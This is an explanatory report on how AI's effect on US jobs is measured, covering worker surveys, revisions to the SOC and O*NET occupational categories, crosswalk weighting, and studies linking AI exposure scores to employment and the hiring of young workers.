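A survey can start from the workforce. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed adults in July 2026. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so people couldn't sign themselves up. Respondents said which of ten common work tasks they perform and whether they use AI for them. Among people who perform each task, the share using AI for it is 57% for designing computer systems or software, 46% for analysing data, 39% for reading work documents and 25% for maintaining records. Claude's logs make systems design look like a specialty of one small group, but in the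 survey the highest adoption rate is little more than twice the lowest.

Epoch AI also asked respondents whether AI now does all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Chat logs don't record this. One in five said yes for at least one task, most often analysing data (7.1%), reading documents (5.7%) or maintaining records (5.3%). This comes closer to measuring lost work than any usage share does, but it counts the people who stopped delegating rather than those who used to receive the work. Two members of a team may be describing the same analyst, who may have moved on to other projects.

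The sample is also too small to reveal much about particular occupations. Legal occupations account for 0.8% of US jobs, so a survey of 1,106 workers would include about nine legal workers, perhaps none of them paralegals. Reaching 100 legal workers would take about 12,500 respondents. In the data that Yin and Ogut use from the larger survey by Bick and colleagues, only 270 detailed occupations have at least five respondents. Yin and Ogut propose linking platform logs to such surveys, which would provide the adoption rate while the logs provide the detail about tasks.

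Such a link would still miss people who have already lost their jobs if the survey, like Epoch AI's, includes only employed people. An analyst who has been out of work since a chatbot took over their assignments couldn't take part, and the results would reflect their case only if a former colleague was in the sample and remembered who used to do the work.

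## What happens when the occupational categories change?

Even a survey that reached every worker, including those who had lost their jobs, would have to sort the answers into occupations, and the US government revises its list of occupations about once a decade. The number of workers or AI conversations assigned to an occupation can therefore change because the work changed or only because the list did. A payment rule that compares an occupation before and after AI has to distinguish between these causes.

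### From the Dictionary to the 2028 revision

Before O\*NET, the Labor Department described jobs in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which was first published in 1939 and last revised in 1991, when it covered more than 12,000 occupations. O\*NET has since replaced the Dictionary, but federal regulations have kept it in use. They still cite it 23 times, including in rules on disability, immigration and labour standards (O\*NET, 2024). Some agencies have moved to O\*NET, while others are still exploring the change.

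The federal government first issued the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the Census Bureau based its 1980 and 1990 occupation codes on the 1980 edition, but few other federal sources used it. The major sources all became comparable only with the 2000 edition, so consistent counts of an occupation across federal datasets go back about 25 years at most.

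The number of detailed occupations rose from 662 in 1977 to 867 in 2018. The 2018 revision added a net total of only 27, but that figure omits changes that offset each other, such as one code splitting while two others merge. The largest changes were in healthcare and computing. Computing also dominates Claude's logs, so the occupations with the most recorded AI use are among those with the least stable codes.

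### Who decides, and how long it takes

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes the final decisions, acting on recommendations from the SOC Policy Committee. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chairs the committee, which has members from more than a dozen agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service.

Anyone can request a new occupation by responding to a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The committee asks which duties everyone in the occupation performs, how the work differs from that of existing occupations, which job titles people use, roughly how many workers there are and who employs them. In August 2024, for example, the American Educational Research Association requested a separate occupation for education researchers (AERA 2024).

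The committee requires a proposed occupation to involve distinct work, and at least one of the two agencies that count the whole workforce, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, has to be able to measure it. The committee sets no minimum size and gives no weight to the number of comments or the perceived importance of the workers. But household surveys record only a job and a very brief description of its main duties, so coders can't make fine distinctions between similar jobs. People who supervise AI agents might fail the measurement requirement for years if they are scattered across many industries and describe their work in different ways.

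The committee also disregards any use of the codes for administration, regulation or taxation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that users must judge case by case whether the SOC suits such purposes. A compensation fund could adopt the codes, but its need to pay people wouldn't justify a new one. Groups with money at stake would have to argue for new codes on statistical grounds.

Revisions to the occupational categories take years. For the 2010 edition, OMB requested comments in May 2006 and May 2008 and announced its decisions in January 2009 (OMB, 2009). The 2018 edition took more than five years. OMB scheduled the 2018 crosswalk, the table that translates old codes into new ones, for after the final decisions (OMB, 2016).

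The 2028 revision is still under way. Planning began in late 2023, and OMB opened it to public comment in June 2024 with *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024). In that notice, OMB proposed keeping the existing major groups and asked specifically about care workers and emergency call handlers. Comments closed in August 2024, and the committee was still reviewing them more than a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The schedule in the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* lists the final structure for 2027 and its first use for 2028, but gives no date for the second notice, which will contain the committee's recommendations.

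Until 2028, federal agencies will continue to count workers in categories that OMB set before ChatGPT existed. After that, OMB intends to consider revisions every ten years, so a kind of job that appeared in 2025 and missed the 2028 revision would not get a code until about 2038.

### How O\*NET updates its tasks

O\*NET issues several releases a year, but each one updates only part of the database. Its contractor, RTI International, samples businesses from a commercial register of about 18 million, favouring those likely to employ people in the occupation it is studying. It then samples workers within those businesses. Each worker completes one of three general questionnaires and a short task inventory for their own occupation.

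O\*NET has used this method for about three quarters of occupations. For the rest, including very small and newly emerging ones, it surveys experts such as supervisors, trainers and experienced workers, whom it usually finds through professional associations. O\*NET expected the share of occupations covered by experts to rise from 25% to as much as 40% by February 2027, because fewer businesses and employees were responding. Association members may describe a job differently from non-members who do it.

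Between 2001, when collection began, and May 2023, this programme updated 853 occupations, 115 of them only once. Release 29.0 updated 101 occupations with data from workers and experts, according to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*. Release 31.0, in August 2026, had new task ratings for 205, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). If each release were a typical year's work, updating all 923 occupations with data would take about nine years at the pace of release 29.0 and four and a half at the pace of release 31.0. O\*NET's task file dates each statement, so a researcher can check whether a particular one predates ChatGPT.

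Nestoriak and Oh point out in *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model* that O\*NET survey respondents rate a list of tasks O\*NET has already written. Their ratings can show that a task has declined, but not what replaced it. O\*NET publishes new work separately as "emerging tasks", and release 31.0 lists them for 49 occupations.

The task list differs from one study to the next. Eloundou and colleagues rated 19,265 task statements in 2023, and Mouchel and colleagues rated 18,796 in 2026. Some of the difference may come from how each team handled duplicates, but a change in an occupation's score between the two studies could also reflect a change in its task list.

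### Drafting tasks with language models

O\*NET has begun to use language models to find information its surveys miss. In an early test, Lewis and Morris (*Supplementing the O\*NET Sources of Additional Information*, 2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for professional associations linked to 100 occupations. Analysts at O\*NET's development centre reviewed 3,463 of the suggested links and accepted 1,843, or about 53%. Some of the suggested associations had closed or didn't exist.

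The test also showed that the model had good information on O\*NET's 2010 occupations but very little on the 2019 ones. When the researchers asked it further about an occupation that was new in 2019, it listed tasks from other occupations. They solved this by putting the occupation's description and tasks into the prompt. Anthropic's classifier likewise selects from task statements in its prompt, so this weakness should affect it less. It matters more when someone asks a model to name a conversation's occupation without supplying that information, because the model may favour older codes.

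A later pilot used ChatGPT to draft the tasks themselves. Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025), in *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database*, describe three steps:

1. ChatGPT suggested new tasks that involve drones.
2. Occupational analysts reviewed and edited the suggestions.
3. Experts in the occupations validated them.

The pilot changed the task lists of 55 occupations. It could update many occupations at once, without waiting for each one's turn in the survey, but someone first had to choose drones as the topic. Asking a model about drones won't reveal that paralegals now spend their mornings checking an agent's contract summaries. When models draft tasks, one language model could also help write the list to which another assigns conversations. Expert review is the main safeguard against both making the same mistake.

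Further changes are likely. In a June 2026 notice, the Labor Department asked for public comments on modernising O\*NET and mentioned making the data more current and detailed (Federal Register, 2026).

### New work under old codes

A new kind of job usually appears first as a new title under an existing code. The economists Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller measured this in *New Frontiers* (2024) by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the Bureau updates with titles that people write on census forms. They estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. They also found that innovations complementing an occupation's output tend to generate new titles, while those automating its work slow the appearance of new ones.

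The 60% figure covers nearly eighty years, and much less new work would appear between two editions ten years apart. It also counts new job titles, most of which fit under an existing code, and this can hide displacement. If firms let go of 10,000 paralegals who summarised documents and hired 10,000 people to manage AI tools, and the government coded both groups as paralegals, the occupation's employment wouldn't change, even though the people hired might not be the ones who lost their jobs.

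Interviewing workers can reveal tasks that occupational lists omit. According to Nordqvist's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026), Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. That is about 13 per occupation, while O\*NET's own lists average about twenty. The interview-based lists matched 75% of O\*NET's tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). The unmatched quarter might be work that has died out or that this small group didn't mention. Some of the 79 tasks may also be finer descriptions of work that O\*NET covers in general terms.

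Classifiers tend to hide these gaps because many of them pick the nearest task on the list. Nestoriak and Oh, researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, work with a survey that records each job's critical tasks as free text. Their program turns each description into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and finds the O\*NET task with the most similar numbers. In a manual review of 230 matches, they estimated match quality at 84.7%. But the program can find a most similar task even for work that O\*NET doesn't list, so new work shows up as growth in an old task, perhaps one from a different occupation. The free-text answers are still valuable because someone can read them again when the list changes.

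### Dividing a code's history

When a new edition splits one code in two, the crosswalk shows which new codes the old one became. It doesn't show how much of the old code's usage belongs to each. Researchers have to supply weights:

C<sub>j,t</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>kj</sub> × C<sub>k,t</sub>

Here C<sub>k,t</sub> is the number of conversations under old code *k* in year *t*, and w<sub>kj</sub> is the portion of them that goes to new code *j*. The weights for each old code add up to 1.

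As a hypothetical example, suppose the 2028 edition replaced paralegals with two occupations, litigation paralegals (300,000 workers) and contract paralegals (100,000). An AI company's 2027 sample has 60,000 conversations under the old paralegal code. Its 2028 sample has 20,000 for litigation paralegals and 60,000 for contract paralegals. The apparent trend depends on how the company divides the 2027 conversations between the two occupations.

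| How the 60,000 are divided | Litigation, 2027 | Contracts, 2027 | Litigation, change to 2028 | Contracts, change to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of workers (75:25) | 45,000 | 15,000 | −56% | +300% |
| By 2028 conversations (25:75) | 15,000 | 45,000 | +33% | +33% |
| By recoding the 2027 conversations | 24,000 | 36,000 | −17% | +67% |

If a rule took effect when an occupation's AI use doubled, contract paralegals would qualify under the first method only. Dividing by number of workers assumes that AI use per worker was the same in both groups in 2027, and dividing by 2028 conversations assumes that use grew at the same rate in both, so each method assumes part of what the data should show.

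Recoding avoids these assumptions, but it requires the original conversations or good summaries of them, which outsiders don't have.

Published task counts can narrow the range. If 18,000 of the 2027 conversations match tasks that only litigation paralegals do, 27,000 match tasks that only contract paralegals do, and 15,000 match tasks that both do, then contract paralegals had between 27,000 and 42,000 conversations in 2027. This rules out the first two methods in the table, which gave them 15,000 and 45,000. Their use would have grown by between 43% and 122%, so it may or may not have doubled.

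Merging codes is simpler, because the company can add the old histories together. But if AI use had risen sharply in one of the old occupations and stopped growing in the other, the merged figures would no longer show the difference.

Crosswalks can also drop people from the data. Yin and Ogut needed one for five of their ten exposure measures, because those measures use different occupation codes from the Census survey that supplied their employment data. The crosswalk kept only 65.9% of their 13.1 million records, each covering one person in one year, so about 4.5 million dropped out. A new edition of the SOC could cause the same kind of loss, although this one came from matching two code lists that were in use at the same time.

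The lost records were also concentrated in higher-skill occupations. Of the people whose records were lost, 47% had at least a bachelor's degree and 39% were women, compared with 31% and 50% of those who remained. A fund that relied on this crosswalk would have no score for about a third of the workers in the survey, including many of the professionals who use AI most.

Payments across borders would need another crosswalk. The International Labour Organization's classification, ISCO, has 436 groups at its most detailed level, about half as many as the SOC. It puts paralegals in the same group as bailiffs and law clerks. A country that counts workers in ISCO groups couldn't report its number of paralegals to an international fund without assuming weights, as in the example above. Some countries, including Britain, use their own lists, which would add another step.

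### When the list drops what AI does

Updating O\*NET's task lists could remove evidence of displacement. O\*NET asks people who currently do a job which tasks are part of it. If AI takes over a task, fewer workers will report doing it, so the task could drop from core to supplemental and might eventually leave the list.

Suppose a paralegal's job has five tasks that take equal time. AI can fully speed up two of them (a score of 1 each), partly speed up two more (0.5 each) and do nothing for the fifth, so the exposure score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. Firms then hand the first two tasks over to AI and employ fewer paralegals. After O\*NET drops those tasks, the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. A programme that supported occupations scoring above 0.5 would include paralegals before the layoffs but not after the update.

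Usage attribution has the same problem. Suppose one of the dropped tasks was summarising witness testimony, and law firms' software now sends 100,000 such requests a month to a chatbot company. Anthropic's prompt requires a best match, so its classifier would choose the closest remaining task, which might belong to editors or court reporters. Microsoft's method allows a conversation to match nothing, so the requests might end up with no category. Either way, paralegals' recorded usage would fall just as AI took over that work completely.

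Whole occupations can disappear in a similar way. If an occupation shrinks until surveys can no longer measure it, it no longer meets the committee's requirement, and its remaining workers may be counted in a residual category whose title ends in "All Other". O\*NET doesn't collect task data for these categories, so no conversation could be matched to a task in them.

A worker's occupational code can also change when their tasks change. The SOC's coding guidelines place a worker who does several kinds of work in the occupation that requires the highest skill or, if they require equal skill, the one that takes up the most time. If AI takes over a paralegal's routine work and the paralegal spends the freed time managing the office, a coder may reclassify them as a manager. The statistics would then show one fewer paralegal, although nobody lost a job.

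These effects would build up slowly, because O\*NET revisits an occupation only every few years and keeps supplemental tasks on its lists. The SOC committee also tries to preserve continuity between editions. Over a year or two, errors in classifying conversations will probably matter much more. But a twenty-year compensation programme would span at least one SOC revision and several rounds of task updates.

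### Freezing a base year

One remedy is to keep the categories of a base year. A fund could take the 2018 SOC and the last O\*NET release before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and classify every later conversation and worker under them. Requests to summarise testimony would still count as paralegals' work even if paralegals no longer did it. No occupational code would split, and the exposure formula would keep all five tasks.

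But federal agencies would not freeze their own data. They will begin publishing employment under the new codes in 2028, and the fund would have to translate the figures back to the old codes. If the new edition merged two old occupations, the fund would no longer have separate counts for them and would have to divide the merged total using old proportions. Suppose the two had 60,000 and 40,000 workers in the base year, and the merged occupation later has 80,000. Applying the old proportions gives 48,000 and 32,000, a 20% fall in each. But the first might actually have lost half its jobs, falling to 30,000, while the second gained a quarter, rising to 50,000.

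New work would fit the frozen list less well every year. Workers in occupations that emerged after the base year would have to be classified under the nearest old code or a residual one, and AI could displace them too. The list might stay in use for decades, as regulations still refer to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles 35 years after its last revision.

Agencies could reduce these problems by classifying the same sample of workers under both the old and new codes whenever an edition changes, so that the weights in the crosswalk come from data. AI companies would have to do the same with a sample of conversations before deleting the original text.

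A fund could also add O\*NET's new tasks to its list while keeping any that O\*NET drops. It would mark each dropped task with the year and the occupation that used to do it, which would preserve the link between paralegals and the work they lost. This needs little new data, since O\*NET keeps its earlier releases available. But the list would be longer and have more near-duplicates. Google's pipeline already missed the correct task in most of its artificial conversations, and more similarly worded entries would probably make it miss more.

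## Do occupations that use more AI lose more jobs?

Even a perfect count of paralegals' AI conversations, using categories that never changed, would not be enough to tell whether AI had eliminated paralegal jobs. Suppose a town's law firms employ 100 paralegals who each prepare 100 contracts a year, and a chatbot lets each prepare 125. If clients still want 10,000 contracts, the firms need 80 paralegals. If contracts get cheaper and clients order 14,000, the firms need 112. Assuming each contract takes the same number of chats, AI use is higher in the second case, where jobs increased.

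AI use can also help one worker and replace another at the same firm. A senior paralegal may have a chatbot write the first drafts that a junior used to write, but the occupation's total shows only that paralegals use AI. Changes in employment can influence AI use too, as *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes. If a firm freezes hiring to save money, the remaining staff may use chatbots more, to do work that a new colleague would have done.

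### Comparing occupations before and after

Nobody can observe the labour market as it would have been without AI, so most researchers compare occupations with each other. A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in a heavily exposed occupation and subtracts the change in a less exposed one over the same period:

effect = (Y<sub>exposed, after</sub> − Y<sub>exposed, before</sub>) − (Y<sub>other, after</sub> − Y<sub>other, before</sub>)

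If the number of paralegals falls by 5% while the number of home health aides rises by 6%, the estimate is −11 percentage points. Attributing all 11 points to AI requires assuming that both occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to without AI. The assumption is harder to defend for late 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, interest rates had been rising since March and technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. Anything else that hurt office employment more than care employment in those months would look like an effect of AI.

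The comparison also depends on AI not changing employment in the less exposed occupation. Suppose AI costs 50 paralegals their jobs and all of them become aides. Nobody is out of work, but each move adds to the estimated job loss twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in the other. If AI instead removes 5% of the jobs in each occupation, the estimate is zero.

In practice, researchers give every occupation *k* an exposure score E and estimate

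Y<sub>k,t</sub> = α<sub>k</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + β × (E<sub>k</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + error

α absorbs permanent differences between occupations, δ absorbs whatever affected all of them in year *t*, and Post is 1 after the release of ChatGPT and 0 before. β is the extra change in employment associated with a higher score, usually one standard deviation higher, so the estimate depends on the choice of score.

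### Observed exposure and projected growth

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic combined the Eloundou ratings with Claude usage in a score called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is rated feasible and Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

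Suppose paralegals spend 20% of their time on standard letters, which their firms' software now has Claude write unaided, and 30% on legal research, which they do with Claude's help. The rest of the job is uncovered. The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the software had Claude do the research unaided too, the score would rise to 0.50.

Computer programmers score highest, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The researchers compared these scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. Forecast growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in coverage. Yin and Ogut express the same result as 0.70 points per standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points of coverage. In an occupation with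 376,200 workers, such as paralegals, a difference of 0.70 points comes to about 2,600 jobs over ten years.

This link is with a forecast, so it is not evidence that jobs have been lost so far. Anthropic acknowledges that the government's occupational forecasts have added little predictive value beyond a simple extrapolation of past trends. If the Bureau's analysts lowered their forecasts for occupations they expected AI to affect, the link would partly reflect a shared expectation about AI's effects. The feasibility ratings alone do not correlate with the forecasts, so the link depends on what the Claude data add to them.

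Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at unemployment, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have an exposure score of zero. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point, so a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%, would have shown up.

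Unemployment rates by occupation often miss people who never found a first job, because the survey lists no occupation for them. The researchers also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. Entry into the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to entry into unexposed ones, a barely statistically significant difference. Older workers showed no such drop. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

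### Changing only the usage data

Yin and Ogut reran the forecast comparison with other exposure scores. They kept the Bureau's forecasts and the employment weights the same, so most of the differences below come from the choice of score, though some sources also cover fewer occupations. The table gives the difference in projected ten-year growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

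| Source of the exposure score | Difference in projected growth |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot applicability score | −1.50 |
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.70 |
| Claude.ai conversation shares, February 2026 | −0.68 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 |
| Claude API shares, February 2026 | +0.34 (not significant) |
| Claude.ai conversation shares, December 2024 | +0.43 (not significant) |
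| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 |
| ChatGPT use | +1.74 |

The ChatGPT estimate is the least informative because OpenAI published the underlying figures for only five broad groups of occupations, so every occupation in a group gets the same value. The scores measure different things, so Yin and Ogut treat the range from −1.50 to +1.74 as a sign of how sensitive the method is, not as bounds on the true effect.

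The survey estimate is harder to dismiss, because it comes from asking workers whether they use AI. It covers only 270 occupations, but its standard error is 0.46, so the positive sign is unlikely to be due to chance. The Bureau generally expects faster growth in occupations where more people use AI. The most likely reason is that professionals use AI a lot and the Bureau expects demand for them to rise, so the estimate is weak evidence of how AI affects their jobs.

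Reweighting to the workforce removes 45% of the published link, but the corrected 0.38 isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Yin and Ogut divide by the representation ratio because they describe observed exposure as weighting the feasibility ratings by conversation shares. Anthropic says use counts once it passes a threshold, and further conversations don't raise the score. If so, a ninefold overrepresentation of programmers wouldn't multiply their score by nine, and dividing by nine would make it far too low.

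The same researchers estimated the effect on actual employment, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. With observed exposure as published, people in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed were 0.14 percentage points less likely to be employed after 2022. Reweighting cut that estimate to 0.01 points, indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot's score, it cut the estimate from 0.19 to 0.11 points, which is still significant.

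The estimate also depended on the date of the usage data. Raw Claude.ai shares from December 2024 gave a fall of 0.12 points, and those from February 2026 gave a fall of 0.22 points. The employment records end in 2024, so the later conversations took place more than a year after the job changes they are supposed to explain. Scores based on those conversations may partly reflect how workers adapted to the changes.

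Consumer and enterprise Claude data disagree less than the opposite signs of their estimates suggest. The signs differ in all three releases that allow the comparison. When Yin and Ogut calculated observed exposure from each channel's data, the consumer estimates ran from −0.08 to −0.10 and the enterprise estimates from +0.02 to +0.06. But none of the enterprise estimates differs significantly from zero, and with raw conversation shares both channels give negative estimates, between −0.14 and −0.22.

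A more basic problem is that, for six of the ten scores, tests reject the assumption that more and less exposed occupations followed similar trends before 2022. Yin and Ogut use these regressions to compare scores, not to measure AI's effect, and the failed tests are a good reason not to interpret the estimates as AI's effect. The estimates for workers under 25 are no more reliable, since observed exposure gives a positive one and Copilot's score gives a negative one.

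Investors are using the disputed scores too. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the asset manager Apollo matched Anthropic's usage data to 321 occupations and reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, with no detectable effect on employment. Wage results are just as sensitive to the choice of score. In Yin and Ogut's data, weekly pay is about 0.4% lower for each standard deviation of observed exposure. With the reweighted version, pay is 0.2% higher, though that difference isn't statistically significant.

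### Payroll records of young workers

The most discussed evidence of job loss comes from payroll records, which are more detailed than surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with over 26 million workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. ADP assigns each job title an occupation code. Titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the Stanford economists fill some gaps with the code the same worker had at another date. They sort occupations into fifths by the half-credit scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

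Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The study's headline figure has risen with each version, but the versions don't all use the same measure. The first, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline after controlling for shocks to individual firms. In November, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16% with the same kind of control. The 2026 version leaves that control out of its headline figure because it requires modelling choices. Without it, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four percentage points, to 19%, in about a year.

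Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer of these young people. Few lost a job they already had. Separations, which include both layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. A count of laid-off workers would miss nearly all of this effect.

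The study also offers evidence on whether heavy AI use matters in itself. Using Anthropic's labels for automation and augmentation, the economists put each occupation's automation share, augmentation share and overall usage into one regression. For 22- to 25-year-olds, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 points lower. The estimates for overall usage (about 3 points lower) and augmentation (slightly positive) were not significant. With later Claude releases, the gap associated with automation was about 8 points.

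The pattern fits the idea that AI reduces entry-level jobs when it replaces work but not when it assists with it. However, Anthropic's labels are weak evidence for such a specific conclusion, because their meaning may have changed between releases.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Google economists attributed the decline in young workers' employment to interest rates (Fortune, 2026), and others have blamed remote work or the end of the technology boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adding one control at a time. The comparison uses firms present in the data since 2018, so it also shows what happened before the pandemic.

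| Control added | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain none of the gap, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. A slump in tech hiring can't account for the gap, because leaving out computing occupations hardly changes it and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

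Researchers still disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of it. The Stanford team followed their method as closely as it could and still found a decline in young people's share of new hires, which suggests that the studies disagree because they used different data.

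Controlling for education halves the gap. If the pandemic damaged the schooling of recent graduates, or demand for graduates weakened for other reasons, the larger estimate includes effects that AI didn't cause. But if AI is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range. The lower one is significant only at the 10% level, and in the sample of firms that starts in 2021 it shrinks to 5.9 points and is no longer significant.

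Employment in exposed and other occupations also did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. Relative to other occupations, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points from 2018–19 to mid-2020, when office staff could work from home, and has since fallen about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. The decline continued for more than three years after they had returned to that level. A correction after the boom can't easily explain such a long decline, but a lasting shift against young office workers could, whatever its cause.

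Finally, ADP's sample doesn't represent the whole economy, because its clients are larger than average and the study follows only firms that survived. In the American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for a comparable period. The two sources agree within professional, information and financial services, at about 21 and 23 points. They conflict most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP figure is −7 and the survey figure is +25. The Census Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference. Some of the jobs missing from the ADP data may have moved to small or new firms that its sample leaves out.

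The economists call their findings descriptive, not causal. Even if AI is one cause, there is no single figure for its share, because different defensible choices of data and controls give 19%, 9% and a figure near zero.

### Other designs

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee measure each occupation's exposure to AI by what the technology can do instead of how much people use it. They argue that AI developers decide what the technology can do, whereas workers and firms decide how much to use it, and their decisions may respond to the same events that change employment. Three language models rated 99,157 small pieces of O\*NET tasks four times, each time as if only the AI of a given stage existed: before chatbots, with chatbots, with reasoning models, and with agents. An occupation's exposure is the rise in its score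 from the first stage to the last.

The researchers compared this rise with the change in employment in the Current Population Survey from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. Over three-year windows ending in 2025, the fall was only 3 to 5%. Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which again suggests fewer entrants rather than more layoffs. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

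Dominski and colleagues ran the same regressions on 2017 to 2022, when generative AI could have had almost no effect, and found no such pattern. This makes slow trends that were already under way a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out shocks that began in 2022. They also used the survey's questions on remote work to test whether it explained the decline. Controlling for the change in each occupation's remote work made almost no difference, but also controlling for its level cut the decline by up to half.

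The decline was concentrated among young workers without a degree, mostly in office support and customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the payroll data. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment among workers up to age 30 clearly diverged by AI exposure. The divergence was weaker in occupations where more than 70% have degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, although public worry has centred on graduates.

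*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) examines job postings and layoffs. Its difference-in-differences design assumes that the effect is proportional to an occupation's exposure score, so it doesn't need a cutoff between exposed and unexposed jobs. Postings fell a little more in exposed occupations and moves into unemployment rose a little more, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The lack of a clear drop in postings doesn't contradict the payroll findings, because firms could advertise as many jobs as before and fill more of them with experienced people.

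Hartley and colleagues also surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, and those who use it at work put it at 25%. Within the same broad occupational group, an extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Heavier users may be recognizing early what AI can do to their jobs, or they may be wrong, but so far the team has found that AI use predicts fear of job loss much better than exposure predicts job loss.

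### Which results survive a change of measure

None of the studies here found mass job loss in heavily exposed occupations up to mid-2026, whichever data source or exposure score they used. Any of them would have detected a collapse in employment, but they could easily have missed smaller effects.

The decline among young workers is nearly as consistent. When the Stanford economists replaced the Eloundou scores with five other indices, including Copilot's, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10 to 13%. Sorting occupations by Claude usage gave similar results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these scores pick out the same office jobs. In *Execution and Evaluation*, a comparison of 364 cognitive occupations, one standard deviation more Claude usage was associated with a 2.6% larger fall in employment from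 2022 to 2025. Controlling for the Eloundou score reduced this to 1.8%, which was no longer significant at the 5% level. *Execution and Evaluation* concludes that the two measures identify nearly the same occupations and can't be separated. Usage data may therefore add little to the 2023 Eloundou scores, and neither measure can distinguish the effect of AI from other reasons firms have hired fewer young office workers.

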